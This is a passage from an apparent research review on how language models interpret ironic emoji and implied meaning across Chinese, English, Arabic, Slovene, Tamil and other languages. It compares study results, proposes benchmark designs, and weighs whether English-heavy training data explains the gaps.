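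Keyboards encouraged Chinese users to choose emoji for the sound of their names. Most type the sound of a word in Latin letters and pick the characters from a list, which also offers emoji. Typing *yao wan le* ("it's doomed") brings up a pill, because *yaowan* means "pill". People now use the pill to say that a website or a celebrity's career is finished. People also use emoji to get past filters. A shark (*shayu*) can replace "kill" (*sha*), and a peach (*tao*) can replace the first syllable of Taobao, a shopping site whose name some rival platforms block.

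These meanings don't carry over to English. An English speaker can recognise the horse and still not know that the writer is angry. Many older Chinese users also take the emoji at face value, according to Sixth Tone. The article is a commentary and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how many people use or understand each pun.

Wordplay also makes old data less reliable. The tweets that Kralj Novak and colleagues used date from 2013 to 2015, Guntuku and colleagues' posts from 2014, and Chen and colleagues' answers from 2020 and early 2021. A heart probably still means affection, but a pun that users invented to avoid a filter may disappear when the platform blocks it.

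### What an answer key has to record

If a test used Cui's camping comment and accepted only "sarcastic", it would mark the usual reading of a 50-year-old Chinese person as wrong. The answer key should record each reader's answer with details such as country and age, as the irony corpus MultiPICo does, and for emoji it should add the reader's main app. It should also include the sender's age and relationship to the recipient, because younger readers gave different answers when these changed. If the test question leaves those details out, there may be no single right answer for a model to give.

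The answer key should have separate entries for the picture, the sender's feeling and the intended meaning of the words. In the swearing example, these are a horse, anger and a profanity. A model that answers "horse" has identified the picture but not what the sender meant. If the key had only one entry, the model could pass just by recognising the picture, or fail without the test showing what it got wrong.

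The answer key should also record the date and the platform. English participants recognised about 95% of the angry faces from Apple, Android and Windows but only 74% of those from WeChat. People respond to a particular drawing of an emoji, while a text model usually receives only its code or name.

To find out what the emoji contributes, researchers need people's judgments of the same message without it. Otherwise a model could get the answer from the words alone. The test also needs smile emoji used sincerely, in realistic numbers, just as the Korean test of indirect speech needed direct statements.

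## How models read emoji

A model that explains messages needs information about who wrote them and about conventions such as younger Chinese users' sarcastic use of the smile emoji. A January 2025 study reported that GPT-4o (2024) and Chinese readers differed on which emoji are ironic, and suggested that English-centred training was part of the reason. The study's design can't establish this, but some other experiments provide relevant evidence.

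### GPT-4o and Weibo posts

*Irony in Emojis* (Zheng, Lyu and Luo, 2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of 82 emoji with scores from Ciron, a corpus of posts from the Chinese site Weibo. To build Ciron, Xiang, Gao and colleagues (2020) picked more than 8,700 posts at random. Five postgraduates, all native Chinese speakers aged 24 to 30, rated each post from 1 (not ironic) to 5 (strongly ironic). Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47. About 11% of the posts received a 4 or 5, and around 3,000 contain emoji.

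Zheng and colleagues gave each emoji the average rating of the posts it appears in:

S(e) = sum of the ratings of all posts containing emoji e ÷ number of those posts

The "kiss" emoji, for example, appears in 27 posts. The annotators rated 23 as 1, two as 2 and two as 3, so the emoji's score is (23 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3) ÷ 27 = 1.22.

The researchers showed GPT-4o a picture of each emoji. They asked it to imagine being a social media user and to rate, from 1 to 11, how likely it would be to use the emoji if it wanted to express irony. They repeated the question three times per emoji and converted the answers to the five-point scale.

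| | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from Ciron | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o | 2.21 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 4.73 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.28, which is statistically significant but weak. For example, GPT-4o rated the smirk emoji as well suited to irony, but one Weibo post uses it just to dare people to read something unnerving.

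Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o overestimates how ironic emoji are. They suggest that its training data may contain too many ironic uses, and that cultural differences and training mainly on English may explain part of the overestimate.

They also added an age and gender to the prompt. Gender made little difference, but GPT-4o's ratings fell as the stated age rose. *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm* (Shi, 2026) reports a survey in which Chinese users differed by age in the same direction, at least for the smile. Ciron can't show whether GPT-4o got the size of the age effect right, because its annotators were all about the same age.

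### Two different questions

The human and model scores are hard to compare because they measure different things. Ciron's scores show how ironic the posts containing an emoji are, while GPT-4o estimated how likely someone being ironic is to choose that emoji. A common emoji can therefore rank high in GPT-4o's estimates and low in Ciron's scores.

The counts in this table are invented. They are for 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them ironic. For simplicity, every ironic post is rated 5 and every sincere post is rated 1.

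| | Emoji A | Emoji B |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic posts that contain it | 300 | 20 |
| Sincere posts that contain it | 900 | 10 |
| Share of ironic posts that use it | 30% | 2% |
| Share of its posts that are ironic | 25% | 67% |
| Score by Ciron's ratings | 2.00 | 3.67 |

If Zheng and colleagues asked someone who knew these posts perfectly, that person would say they were much more likely to use A than B for irony, but the corpus scores rank B above A. The two measures are probably related in real posts, though nobody has measured how closely. A correlation of 0.28 could therefore be poor or fairly good for a model answering this question.

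The difference in averages is also hard to interpret. According to the published label counts, the average rating of all posts in Ciron is about 1.75, almost the same as the emoji average of 1.73. The emoji scores are low mainly because irony is rare on Weibo. GPT-4o's average of 2.21 is equivalent to about 4 on the original 11-point scale, which means it rated the typical emoji as fairly unlikely to be used for irony and hardly suggests that it sees irony everywhere.

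Each emoji also gets the rating of its whole post, even when the words alone make the post ironic. One post in Ciron says that a well-known comedian's routines are great apart from not being funny, and is rated 5. If the writer had added a heart, it would have got a 5 too. Such cases average out for a common emoji, but an emoji that appears in only one or two posts could get a high score because of them.

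*Emojis Decoded* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoided the mismatch by asking ChatGPT a question that people had already answered in an earlier study. ChatGPT, which then ran on models such as GPT-4 (2023), rated from 1 to 7 how willing it would be to use each of 15 emoji for each of seven purposes. Its ratings for irony averaged 1.49 points lower than people's, the largest gap for any purpose. The study used different models and emoji from the Weibo study, but the two results together give no reason to think that GPT models generally overestimate irony in emoji.

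### Whether the gap comes from English

Even if GPT-4o did disagree with Weibo users, it might still be able to recognize how they signal irony. The prompt was in English and mentioned neither China nor Weibo, so it didn't indicate that the model should answer as a Weibo user would.

The study also has no English comparison. GPT-4o might have disagreed just as much with scores from English posts, in which case its English training would not explain the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues say they had no English irony dataset to use. They had considered the English tweets from the 2018 SemEval research competition but rejected them because only 494 contain emoji. That is too few to score 82 emoji well, but it might have been enough for a rough comparison on the most common ones.

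Zhou and colleagues' work on Chinese emoji is more informative because they varied the prompt. They asked GPT models about four emoji uses common on Chinese social media, including the smile and the pill that means "it's doomed". When they only asked for an explanation of the smile, the models described it as friendly. When the prompt mentioned Chinese pop culture, the models explained its ironic use, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese. The models had evidently learned the Chinese convention but didn't apply it by default.

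The pill emoji was harder, and the researchers had to bring up the similar-sounding phrase *yao wan* over several turns before the models explained it correctly. The models also falsely claimed that Chinese users commonly use the pill to refer to the red and blue pills in *The Matrix*. These are only a few examples, and the researchers knew what answer they were looking for. A user who doesn't know that an emoji has a special Chinese meaning wouldn't know what to add to the prompt.

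Naming a country doesn't always help, either. When Zhou and colleagues asked ChatGPT for emoji associated with French users, it gave stereotypes such as a croissant and missed the French preference for hearts. When they had it recommend emoji for tweets as a French user and then as an American one, its choices were much the same.

In an earlier study, *Human vs. LMMs* (2024), Lyu, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4V (2023), a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, describe each of 1,289 emoji in one word, six times. They compared its words with those chosen by American participants. The words differed most for astrological, religious and Japanese symbols, and least for hearts, activities and nature. GPT-4V's descriptions were usually more consistent than people's, but it often misread the Japanese symbols. Lyu and colleagues suggest that it misread them because its training data was mainly English.

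That may be right, but the Americans were a poor standard for Japanese symbols. Their descriptions of these symbols varied a lot, which the researchers attribute to their background, so even a model that read every symbol correctly would have differed from many of them. GPT-4V might also have had trouble making out Japanese characters in a small picture. Descriptions from Japanese speakers, and a second run with the emoji as text codes, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

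### Detecting irony with and without the emoji

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 uses emoji to detect irony in English. They gave it 405 SemEval tweets containing emoji, of which 175 were ironic. GPT-4 classified 81.2% of the tweets correctly with the emoji and 77.0% without them, a difference of about 17 tweets. Always answering "not ironic" would have scored 57%.

One of the tweets reads "work should be fun today", followed by an unhappy face. GPT-4 called it ironic with the emoji and sincere without it. The second answer counts as an error because the gold label applies to the full tweet, but a person who saw only the words might well have agreed with GPT-4. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 takes emoji into account, but not whether it gives them as much weight as people do. In another tweet, the hashtag #EasyDay made a list of exams and dance performances ironic. GPT-4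 recognized the irony only after the researchers removed the unrelated emoji.

In the Arabic test, by contrast, the researchers left the emoji in, and the models had to say whether each emoji was sarcastic, humorous or not ironic. GPT-4 scored 60.1% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 63.1%. Guessing would score about 33%, because the team had balanced the three labels.

GPT-4 scored 21 points lower in Arabic than in English, but this is weak evidence about its Arabic because the tests differed. In the Arabic test, it chose from three labels instead of two and judged the emoji instead of the whole tweet. Telling sarcasm from humour may be difficult in any language, and neither test has a human baseline. Without a version of the Arabic test that leaves out the emoji, nobody can tell how much GPT-4 relied on them there.

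### EMODIS: the same emoji in two contexts

*EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2026; first released in November 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether a model changes its interpretation of an emoji when the context changes. It has 1,000 items, all written by hand. Each has a sentence with an ambiguous emoji, a question about it, and two short contexts that lead to different answers. In one item, a woman posts a bomb emoji after an announcement. The bomb means explosive news if the announcement was shocking, but a weapon if people were discussing military action.

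The benchmark has two measures of accuracy:

- Query accuracy = number of correct answers ÷ (2 × number of pairs)
- Pair accuracy = number of pairs with both answers correct ÷ number of pairs

A model that always gave the same meaning for an emoji could reach 50% on query accuracy but would score 0% on pair accuracy. The table gives pair accuracy for four kinds of context and overall, with query accuracy in the last column.

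| | Timing | Topic | Cultural background | Social intent | All pairs | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.3 | 92.7 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 64.5 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 58.8 | 75.2 |
| ERNIE Bot 4.0 (2023) | 54.2 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 44.7 | 52.5 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | 63.1 | 48.3 | 55.1 | 28.5 | 48.0 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 36.4 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 36.7 | 58.5 |

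The two totals also show that GPT-4 got exactly one answer right in about 33% of pairs and neither in about 8%, compared with 4% and 7% for people. Nearly all of its 30-point deficit therefore comes from pairs where it interpreted the emoji correctly in only one of the two contexts. This would happen if GPT-4 favoured one meaning for each emoji, but random errors on a quarter of the questions would also produce exactly one right answer in about 37% of pairs.

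Huang and colleagues tried to measure this more directly, but their figures conflict. They report that GPT-4 gave different answers in the two contexts in only 40.6% of pairs. But it got both answers right in 58.8% of pairs, and the two correct answers always differ, so the first figure should be at least 58.8%. A smaller check covers three emoji that had literal and figurative meanings equally often, so the figurative meaning was correct in 41 of 82 cases. GPT-4 chose it 47 times, and the much weaker LLaMA-7B chose it 71 times.

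All four models did worst or nearly worst on questions about social intent, such as whether an emoji is friendly or patronising, or whether a gesture shows real acceptance or dismissal. These questions are the closest to irony. GPT-4 scored 35 points below people on social intent, compared with 26 points below on cultural background.

However, the cultural items don't test whether a model knows another community's conventions. All the published prompts and examples are in English, and the paper mentions no other language. The context also supplies the clue, such as a holiday invitation or a display of collectibles, whereas a model needs cultural knowledge that the message doesn't contain to interpret a smile emoji from a young WeChat user.

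GPT-4 also graded the answers, including its own, but this seems to have made little difference. On a sample that people also graded, GPT-4 gave itself a pair accuracy of 59.6%, and people gave it 60.1%. GPT-4 and the human graders agreed on at least 90% of verdicts for every model. GPT-4's 11-point lead over Gemini 2.5, a much newer model, is harder to explain. The models had to answer in a single word or phrase, which may have suited some better than others, so the ranking should be treated with caution.

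### A sentiment marker in 19 languages

Jahan, Fan and colleagues (2024) report a more optimistic result in *Unlocking Cross-Lingual Sentiment Analysis through Emoji Interpretation*. They collected tweets in 19 languages from the 32 countries in the 2018 football World Cup and tried to infer each tweet's sentiment from its emoji alone. GPT-4o first labelled 5,030 emoji as positive, neutral or negative. Adding up the labels of a tweet's emoji gave the right sentiment 77.71% of the time. Giving priority to the first emoji raised this to 81.43%.

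But a result counted as "right" here if it matched the gold label, which also came from GPT-4o. GPT-4o had labelled each full tweet, with instructions to consider the emoji. If it relied heavily on the emoji, the emoji alone would predict its label. The 81.43% mostly measures how consistent GPT-4o is with itself. If it misread the smile the same way in both steps, the error would count as a success.

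GPT-4o did less well in the only comparison with people. Its labels matched the most common human label for 373 of 615 emoji (61%). The human labels came from Kralj Novak and colleagues' annotators, who had labelled European tweets. The 61% match was GPT-4o's best result, achieved when it was given each emoji's picture, text code and description together.

The paper also doesn't report how many of the tweets were positive, so readers can't tell how well a program that always answered "positive" would have done. Even with better labels, the study would provide little evidence about irony, because a tweet can be clearly negative without being ironic.

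### Other languages and newer models

Two smaller results suggest that GPT models are not always better with emoji in English. In *Pictorial constituents & the metalinguistic performance of LLMs*, Storment (2025) asked GPT-4o whether sentences were acceptable when an emoji replaced a word or part of one. The model matched native speakers' judgments 69.5% of the time in Spanish and 63.3% in English. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 guess which emoji a tweet originally contained, from a list of about 20. It was right for 22.1% of English tweets and 20.1% of Spanish ones. Neither task involves irony, and Spanish is one of the languages with the most text online, so results could be quite different in a language with much less, such as Yoruba.

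*Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference with emoji puzzles. Leading models that accept images did fairly well at turning emoji into common English expressions, but with Chinese idioms they often recovered only some of the characters. However, the Chinese puzzles can depend on words that sound alike, as the pill does, so they may be harder in any case.

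*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) examined the emoji that eight models from 2024 and 2025 chose for sentences in Bangla, English and Hindi. Sadab and Sakhawat trained a simple program to infer a sentence's emotion from the emoji. Its F1 fell by 0.25 on average when they trained it on one language and tested it on another, although the models used almost the same emoji in all three. They conclude that the models use the same emoji to mean different things in different languages. But the sentences were not translations of each other and came from collections with different labelling rules. The researchers warn, when discussing another analysis, that differences between such collections may come from subject matter or style.

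For models released in 2026, almost all the evidence comes from English text. Zhang and Yu (2026), in *Emo-Jev*, tested five of the newest inexpensive models on 784 SemEval tweets. When the models were asked only for a label, Qwen 3.7 Plus classified 87.1% correctly, Gemini 3.8 Flash 85.7%, Doubao-Seed-2.0-mini 84.3%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 83.4% and GPT-6 Luna 79.0%. Three of the top four come from Chinese companies, although the tweets were in English. Based on counts in the earlier studies, only about 90 of the tweets contain emoji, and Zhang and Yu don't score those separately.

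A collection in which every tweet has an emoji may not be better. In *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score*, James, Christofilogiannis and colleagues (2026) used one of more than 16,000 English tweets, on which a simple classifier built on RoBERTa (2019) detected sarcasm with an F1 of 0.99. James and colleagues take this as a sign that particular emoji give the label away, so a high score may reflect only shortcut learning.

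There seem to be no published tests of ironic emoji, in any language, on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

### Separating culture from language

The benchmark in *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tests whether models can tell how people would feel in the same scenarios translated into seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The correct answer can differ between languages because each reflects the norms of a particular culture. But Chinese text is always paired with Chinese norms, so a model that gets the Chinese version wrong may have misread the language or lacked knowledge of the culture.

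A test of emoji could vary language and community independently. It could use the camping message from Cui's experiment, "You chose a good place", in both Chinese and English. For each language, the test would describe the sender and recipient as either young WeChat users in China or young Americans, and end the message with a smile, a wink or no emoji. All 12 versions are plausible, since Chinese colleagues at an international company may write to each other in English and some Americans text in Chinese. Bilingual readers from each community would provide the human answers.

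As a made-up example, suppose a smile emoji raises the share of young Chinese readers who see sarcasm in the message from 20% to 60%, but raises the share of Americans who do only from 20% to 25%. A model that understands the convention should reproduce both increases, whichever language the message is in. Repeating the test without naming a community would show which one the model assumes.

| Where the model goes wrong | Most likely cause |
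|---|---|
| Chinese messages, whichever community sent them | It reads Chinese less well |
| Messages between Chinese users, in both languages | It doesn't know the Chinese convention |
| Messages between Chinese users, but only in English | It links the convention to the Chinese language, not to the people |
| Only when the prompt names no community | It knows the convention but assumes a different community |

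Zhou and colleagues' results for the smile fit the last row, though a handful of prompts can't settle it.

A test should ask people and models the same question, such as how likely it is that the sender really liked the place. Some scenes should include sincere smiles. The test should show each model the emoji both as a text code and as a picture, because a model may interpret the convention correctly in text but fail to recognise the drawing.

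Results from only a few readers can be unreliable. In Sadab and Sakhawat's study, three Bangla speakers rated how well the emoji fitted 290 sentences. Differences between the raters accounted for 22% of the variation in the scores, and differences between the models for 0.7%. Claude 3 Haiku (2024) came first when the researchers left out one rater and last when they left out another. They estimate that a reliable ranking would have taken 27 raters. Measuring what share of readers see sarcasm in a particular message takes even more readers. A result of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 30 readers and about 10 with 100. At 100 readers per version, the camping message alone would need 1,200 answers.

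## Whether English-heavy training data explains the gaps

When a model misses a hint in Chinese or Tamil, researchers often suspect that its training data is the cause. Zheng and colleagues suggested this for GPT-4o's ratings of Chinese emoji, and Singh and colleagues suggested it for models' weaker translations from Tamil and Malayalam. The explanation is reasonable, because most models are trained on far more English than any other language, but neither team tested it.

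A model may do worse on implied meaning in a language because it was trained on less text in that language. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on data that differs only in the amount of Tamil. If the hypothesis is right, the copy trained on more Tamil should understand more Tamil hints. If it improved just as much on plain statements, the extra text would have taught it Tamil in general rather than the conventions behind hints in particular.

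### What developers disclose

Meta is one of the few large developers to publish the multilingual share of its training data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), about 50% of Llama 3's training tokens were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The multilingual share was even smaller for Llama 2 (2023), whose data was 89.7% English and about 2% other human languages, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025). Most of the rest was code.

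A small share of training data can still be a lot of text. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) puts the training data of Llama 3.1 (2024) at about 15 trillion tokens. If 8% of that was multilingual, the model was trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens in languages other than English. A.X-3.1 (2025), which the Korean company SK Telecom built with a focus on Korean, was trained on about 3 trillion tokens. More than 10% of these were Korean, or at least 300 billion, and most of the rest were English, so even a model made for Korean users can learn mainly from English.

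Meta's published mix doesn't divide the 8% of multilingual data by language, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much more Korean text A.X-3.1 was trained on than Llama. The hypothesis also doesn't specify whether a language's share of the training data or the amount of text matters. The amount should matter most if a model just needs enough examples of a convention, but the share should matter most if languages compete for the model's capacity.

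Most developers publish less than Meta about the mix of languages in their training data. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Gemma 2's developers give no exact proportions, Qwen2.5's don't reveal theirs, and Aya Expanse's don't discuss the subject. *Do You Know About My Nation?* lists Mistral's mix as unknown and GPT-4's as not public. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives more detail. It divides the 315 billion tokens from one later phase of training among five named sources, including 55.51% from a collection of educational web pages and 8.38% from Wikipedia, but this breakdown doesn't show the share of each language.

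Outsiders can use a model's tokeniser to estimate some of what developers don't disclose about their data. A common type of tokeniser builds its vocabulary by repeatedly joining the pairs of fragments that occur together most often, so the order of the joins contains clues about the text used to build it. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) applies this idea to the vocabulary that Meta added for Llama 3 and estimates that 48.5% of the text behind it was non-English, six times the 8% that Meta reports for the model's training data. The two figures don't conflict, because developers can build a tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another, but this also makes the method a poor guide to the model's training data.

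Nobody outside the companies that build the leading models can compare how well those models understand hints in each language with that language's share of the training data. Researchers have to use substitutes for that share, such as the country a model comes from or the number of people who speak a language.

### Rival explanations

At least five other explanations could produce the same gap.

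| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Too little text in the language | Adding text in the language improves scores on hints, with everything else unchanged |
| Model size | The gap with English narrows as models get larger |
| Culture, not language | The model misses a Tamil custom in English too, but understands Tamil hints that English speakers also use |
| Tuning by English-speaking raters | The gap widens during tuning, and raters from the community can narrow it |
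| Poor test items | Native speakers also score lower, and repairing the items closes the gap |
| Knowledge that the model has but doesn't use | A different prompt closes the gap without any training |

The tuning in the fourth row comes after the initial training, when developers have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. If most raters speak English, they may reward interpretations that make sense to English speakers. No published study seems to have isolated how this affects models' understanding of implied meaning.

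Faulty test questions clearly account for some reported gaps. Repairing a mathematics test nearly closed GPT-5's gap between English and French, and hints are harder to translate than arithmetic. The explanations can also overlap. For example, a model trained on little Tamil text will probably know less about Tamil customs, so evidence for the cultural explanation doesn't always count against the training-data hypothesis.

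### Model origin and size

Among tests of implied meaning, *PILAPS* gives the best support for the training-data explanation. Chinese-made models outscored the others by 14 points in Chinese but only about one point in English. To explain the difference, the paper cites the 8% share of multilingual text in Llama 3's training data and DeepSeek's heavy use of Chinese text.

Tuning could explain this result equally well. *Do You Know About My Nation?* reports that Meta tuned Llama 3 for eight languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Chinese is not on the list. The three Llama models in *PILAPS* may have done badly in Chinese because their initial training included little of it, because Meta didn't tune them for it, or both.

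Model size explains much less of the gap. All three Llama models scored about 11 to 15 points lower in Chinese than in English. The largest has more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest and did much better in both languages, but its gap was nearly as wide.

### Spanish ahead of English

In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) found that English often doesn't come first, although it should if the amount of text determined how well a model understands a language. They tested three models and 480 native speakers on 40 short items in each of 12 languages. In one item, John deceives Mary and Lucy is deceived by Mary. The question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native-speaking linguists adapted the items from English. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers for eight of the languages.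 Guessing would score about 50%.

| Language | People | GPT-4o (2024) | Grok-3 (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| German | 94 | 87 | 82 | 88 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

English ranked sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Catalan than in English, although there is far less Catalan text. Grok-3 did as well in English as in its best languages.

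DeepSeek-V3 also scored lower in Chinese than either American model, and 20 points lower in Chinese than in Italian. This result is hard to explain if *PILAPS* shows that Chinese companies' models do well in Chinese because they were trained on more of it.

Moskvina and colleagues had no figures for training data, so they used the number of speakers as a proxy. Among languages with non-Latin scripts, models tended to score higher on those with more speakers. Among languages in Latin script the effect was small, and for DeepSeek-V3 it was negative. Similarity to Spanish predicted high scores better than similarity to English did. The researchers suggest that tokenisers may handle some languages more efficiently than others, but they didn't test this.

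The results rule out the idea that more training text always means better comprehension. More text may still help up to a point, and English and Spanish may both be past it. Japanese is harder to explain this way, because it is also common online, yet the models scored close to chance.

The items may be part of the reason. Items like the one about Mary depend on who did what to whom, and languages differ in how clearly they mark this. People found the items easy in every language, but a model that must answer in one word, without reasoning first, may depend more on that marking. The items also don't involve hinting, so a model could work out who deceived whom in Spanish without knowing how Spanish speakers politely refuse an invitation.

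### Words that are too common

In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) tested a narrower skill, recognising names. They collected 58,086 names of foods, places, people and other things associated with Arab or Western culture, in both Arabic and English. They put the names into matching sentences in the two languages and asked models to pick them out.

Llama 3.3 70B (2024) found 80.7% of Arab place names in Arabic sentences and 98.6% in English ones. For Western place names, the figures were 95.6% and 99.9%. The model's difficulty was mainly with Arabic, since a lack of information about the Arab world should have lowered its English score too.

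To find out why, Naous and Xu counted how often each Arab name occurs in a large public collection of web text. Models often missed names that occur fewer than ten times in Arabic, as the hypothesis predicts. But they also did badly on names that occur more than a million times, and did best on names that occur roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times.

Many of the most common Arab names are also ordinary words, such as *makloube*, a dish whose name also means "flipped". A Western name such as "lasagna" usually has only one meaning when written in Arabic letters. Some Arab names also look like common words in Persian or Urdu, which use the same script. Models did worst on names that the tokeniser kept as a single piece, especially when that piece had another meaning. This was most obvious in ARBERT (2020), an older model trained only on Arabic, so English-heavy training data can't be the whole cause.

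More Arabic text might therefore help with rare names but do little for ambiguous ones. Idioms raise a similar problem. Strong models in Almheiri and colleagues' test recognised the figurative meaning but often chose it when the context called for the literal one. Picking out a name, however, is much simpler than interpreting a hint.

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) link training text to cultural knowledge more directly in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They had OLMo-7B (2024) write about food and clothing in 110 cultures, then traced what it wrote to its training data. The model named more of the specific foods and clothes it had memorised for cultures that appear often in the data, and none for some cultures that rarely appear. This supports the training-data explanation for gaps in cultural knowledge. A model that has never read about a custom will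 have trouble with a hint that depends on it, though knowing the custom may not be enough to catch the hint.

### Models made for one language or region

A model with extra training in a language should be a good test of whether English-heavy training data explains the gaps. In the two cases where researchers have tried such models on implied meaning, a general model did better.

GaMS 27B, which has extra training on Slovene, scored 0.65 on Brglez and Vintar's larger Slovene test, while the general model Gemma 3 27B scored 0.75. However, the developers of GaMS built it from Gemma 2 (2024), which is older than Gemma 3 (2025), and they consider GaMS undertrained for Slovene. The extra training may have made GaMS better than Gemma 2 at understanding Slovene hints, but not as good as Gemma 3. Brglez and Vintar didn't test Gemma 2, so their results don't show whether the extra training helped.

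GaMS seems to have struggled with more than hints, since it scored 11 points below Gemma 3 even on remarks meant literally. It nearly matched Gemma 3 (0.87 to 0.89) on the smaller test's metaphors, some of which the translators had rewritten around Slovene set phrases. Extra Slovene text might well help most with such phrases, but the test has only about 30 metaphors, so this is weak evidence.

A newer Slovene model, GaMS3-12B, did better on general tests. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports that it clearly beat Gemma 3 12B, a general model of the same size. GaMS3's developers credit the Slovene training. The tests were English benchmarks translated into Slovene, mostly by machine. Slovene models had their clearest advantage on the tests whose translations native speakers had corrected, so bad translations may have hidden some of the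 benefit on the others. Nobody seems to have tested GaMS3 on Brglez and Vintar's questions.

Singh and colleagues' test of four Indian languages included Sarvam-105B (2026), which had dedicated training on such languages, and Gemma 4 31B (2026), which did not. Sarvam led by 4 points (three questions) on the Hindi multiple-choice questions but trailed by 10 points in Punjabi, 13 in Tamil and 18 in Malayalam. Model size doesn't explain Sarvam's lower scores either, since it is more than three times as large as Gemma.

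The two models differ in too many ways for this to refute the hypothesis. Gemma 4's training data might have included more Tamil than Sarvam's, even if Google didn't make Indian languages a priority. Sarvam may also have had trouble with the format of the test. In translation from Malayalam, it scored between 0.35 and 0.38 on all five phenomena, while Command A scored at least 0.74. Sarvam answered 80% of the Malayalam multiple-choice questions correctly, so it could read the language, and its translations may have had a technical fault, such as being cut off.

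Singh and colleagues blame training data only for the weaker translations from Tamil and Malayalam. They admit that the multiple-choice and inference questions don't consistently show a similar gap. Limited training data may have made it harder for models to translate these languages than to choose the right interpretation.

Researchers could test this more cleanly with two existing models of the same size and design: Llama 3.1 8B and a version that the Korean institute KISTI trained further on 0.5 trillion tokens of Korean and scientific text. Both could take Koo and colleagues' Korean test of indirect speech. A third version, trained further on the same amount of English, would show whether any improvement came from the Korean or just from more training.

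### Changing the prompt

If a model knows a convention but doesn't apply it, a better prompt should help more in the weaker language than in English. GPT models fit this pattern with the Chinese smile emoji, which they explained correctly once the prompt mentioned Chinese pop culture.

Changing the language of the instructions has had mixed effects. When Brglez and Vintar gave the instructions in English on the larger Slovene test, GaMS's score fell from 0.65 to 0.57, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B's rose from 0.43 to 0.51, and GPT-5's changed by only about one point. The stories and remarks stayed in Slovene, so the models probably differed in how well they followed instructions in each language.

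*PILAPS* has more direct evidence. The table shows how much lower each Llama model scored in Chinese than in English with the prompt that asked it to consider what the speaker was thinking.

| Model | Gap with the plain prompt | Gap with the prompt about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 12.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 14.9 | 18.6 |

The two larger models gained more in Chinese than in English, so they may have had some knowledge they weren't using. But most of their gap remained, and the smallest model's gap grew.

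In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) gave models a prompt summarizing either Grice's maxims or relevance theory, which holds that listeners expect a remark to be worth the effort of interpreting it. The models then reasoned using that theory before answering questions from PragMega, the English test that parts of *PILAPS* and the smaller Slovene test are based on.

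The summary of Grice's theory raised every model's score over the better of two ordinary prompts, with gains ranging from 3.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 9.6 for phi-4 (2024). Scores rose most on irony, where GPT-4o was below the human average with the ordinary prompts and matched it with the new ones. Just naming the theory raised larger models' scores by 1 to 3 points. The name doesn't explain how to read irony, so these models must already have learned something useful that the ordinary prompts didn't bring out.

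Sato and colleagues used only the five parts of the test that deal with non-literal meaning, so any prompt that discouraged literal answers could have produced part of the gain. The 520 questions probably come from about 104 stories, each repeated with the options in different orders. *PILAPS* lists 25 irony stories from the same source, and Sato and colleagues have 125 irony questions, which suggests five versions of each story. If so, the 9.6-point gain amounts to about ten stories.

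They tested only English. Their results suggest that models have unused knowledge of implied meaning, but not that this explains why models do worse in other languages. Grice's maxims may also help less with set phrases. A model that didn't know the Tamil invitation "wet your hands and go" could use the maxims to tell that the remark was odd, but would still have to guess what it meant.

### Training on explained hints

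Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understand the Implication* that ordinary text seldom explains what a hint means. If they are right, the kind of text a model is trained on may matter more than the amount. They built a training set of about 66,000 examples, each with a question, an indirect reply, the right answer and a short explanation.

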